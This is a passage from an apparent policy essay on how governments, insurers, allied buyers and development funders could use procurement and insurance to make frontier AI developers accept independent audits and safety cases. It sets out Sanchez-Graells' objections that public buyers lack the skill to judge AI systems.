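They also want governments to require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to require audits and charge careless developers more. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe. A government would therefore have to accept a limit on coverage. With a limit of $500 million, an insurer would pay the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one, so it would have no financial reason to reduce damage above the limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance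 suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

### Buying together

Several allied governments could combine their orders or adopt the same clause. Suppose seven governments each spend $10 million a year with a developer. In the earlier example, none of them alone spends enough to persuade it to pay for an audit that causes little delay, but their combined $70 million is enough. If each government insists on its own $10 million audit, however, C rises to 70, and together they would need to spend $360 million to keep the developer. Agreeing to accept one another's audits could therefore matter more than buying jointly.

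Seven medium-sized countries might be able to do this without the United States. They would have to accept that other countries would get the audited model without paying for the audit, and that the US government might object if the rule mostly affected American companies. No group of governments appears to buy frontier AI this way yet.

A common overseer of auditors could make it easier for governments to trust the same audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors, that would set standards for AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. Standards could still vary between countries, though too much variation would bring back the cost of separate audits.

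Development banks and charities could use their funding to set standards for AI in poorer countries, much as UN agencies do for vaccines by buying only prequalified ones. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers had found 234 algorithms in the public sector in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding.

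They wrote the paper for a foundation that carries out such audits. They also focus mostly on systems that make decisions about people, such as one that scores the risks facing 3.9 million children, so their proposal might not lead to tests for dangerous capabilities. The foundation finished auditing the child-welfare system in 2020, but the full audit remains unpublished. A funder that wants others to learn from an evaluation would also have to require its publication.

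### Whether public buyers can judge AI

Some proposals depend on officials understanding complicated technical evidence. In a prize-winning project for a 2024 AI governance course, Nicolai suggested that public buyers ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nicolai argues that American and British agencies could do this under their existing procurement frameworks.

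A company bidding to supply a benefits chatbot might claim, for example, that nobody could use it to make a pathogen. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks certain knowledge and that filters catch dangerous questions, and support each with test results. The company could reuse most of this for its next customer, so W would be low, but it would need a new argument about the risks to people claiming benefits. Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure, and METR's specialists found its weak points. A purchasing officer in a benefits agency would probably struggle to find such weaknesses.

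Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, argues in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* that buyers should not act as regulators because they lack the technical skill and institutional position. AI companies, he argues, would fill the gap with standards and tests that suited their interests. He points out that schools don't test the paint on the toys they buy, because they can rely on standards and independent laboratories.

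He makes a longer case against British policy in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, drawing on workshops that UK regulators held in 2022 with 23 buyers and sellers of algorithmic systems. Some buyers had trouble recognising that a product contained an algorithm, and some sellers complained that competitors won contracts by quoting only their best test results. The sample was small, and buyers may have learned a lot since then, but frontier models have also become harder to assess.

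A separate body could do the testing instead, as WHO does for UNICEF. Sanchez-Graells partly agrees. He proposes an independent authority that would approve every public-sector AI project at first, then exempt buyers that had shown they could manage alone. Contracts could refer to minimum requirements set by law, so officials would not have to write their own. He is more sceptical of private auditors, because buyers who can't judge an AI system may not be able to judge an audit of it either.

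He also doubts that AI can be certified like paint, because a laboratory can test paint without knowing which toy it will go on, while the risks of an AI system depend on how people use it. This objection is strong against a general certificate for software that detects benefit fraud, but weaker for dangerous capabilities. If a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, it can do so whether the tax office or a hospital bought it, although different filters may make the ability easier or harder to use.

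A public assessor would still need access that developers may not want to give. METR depends on Anthropic's permission for what it sees and for much of what it can publish. A government could require developers to grant access to be eligible for its contracts, and could let the assessor show confidential evidence to a few cleared officials. The assessor would also need independence from the agencies it served, because some, such as the Pentagon, may want a model with fewer safeguards.
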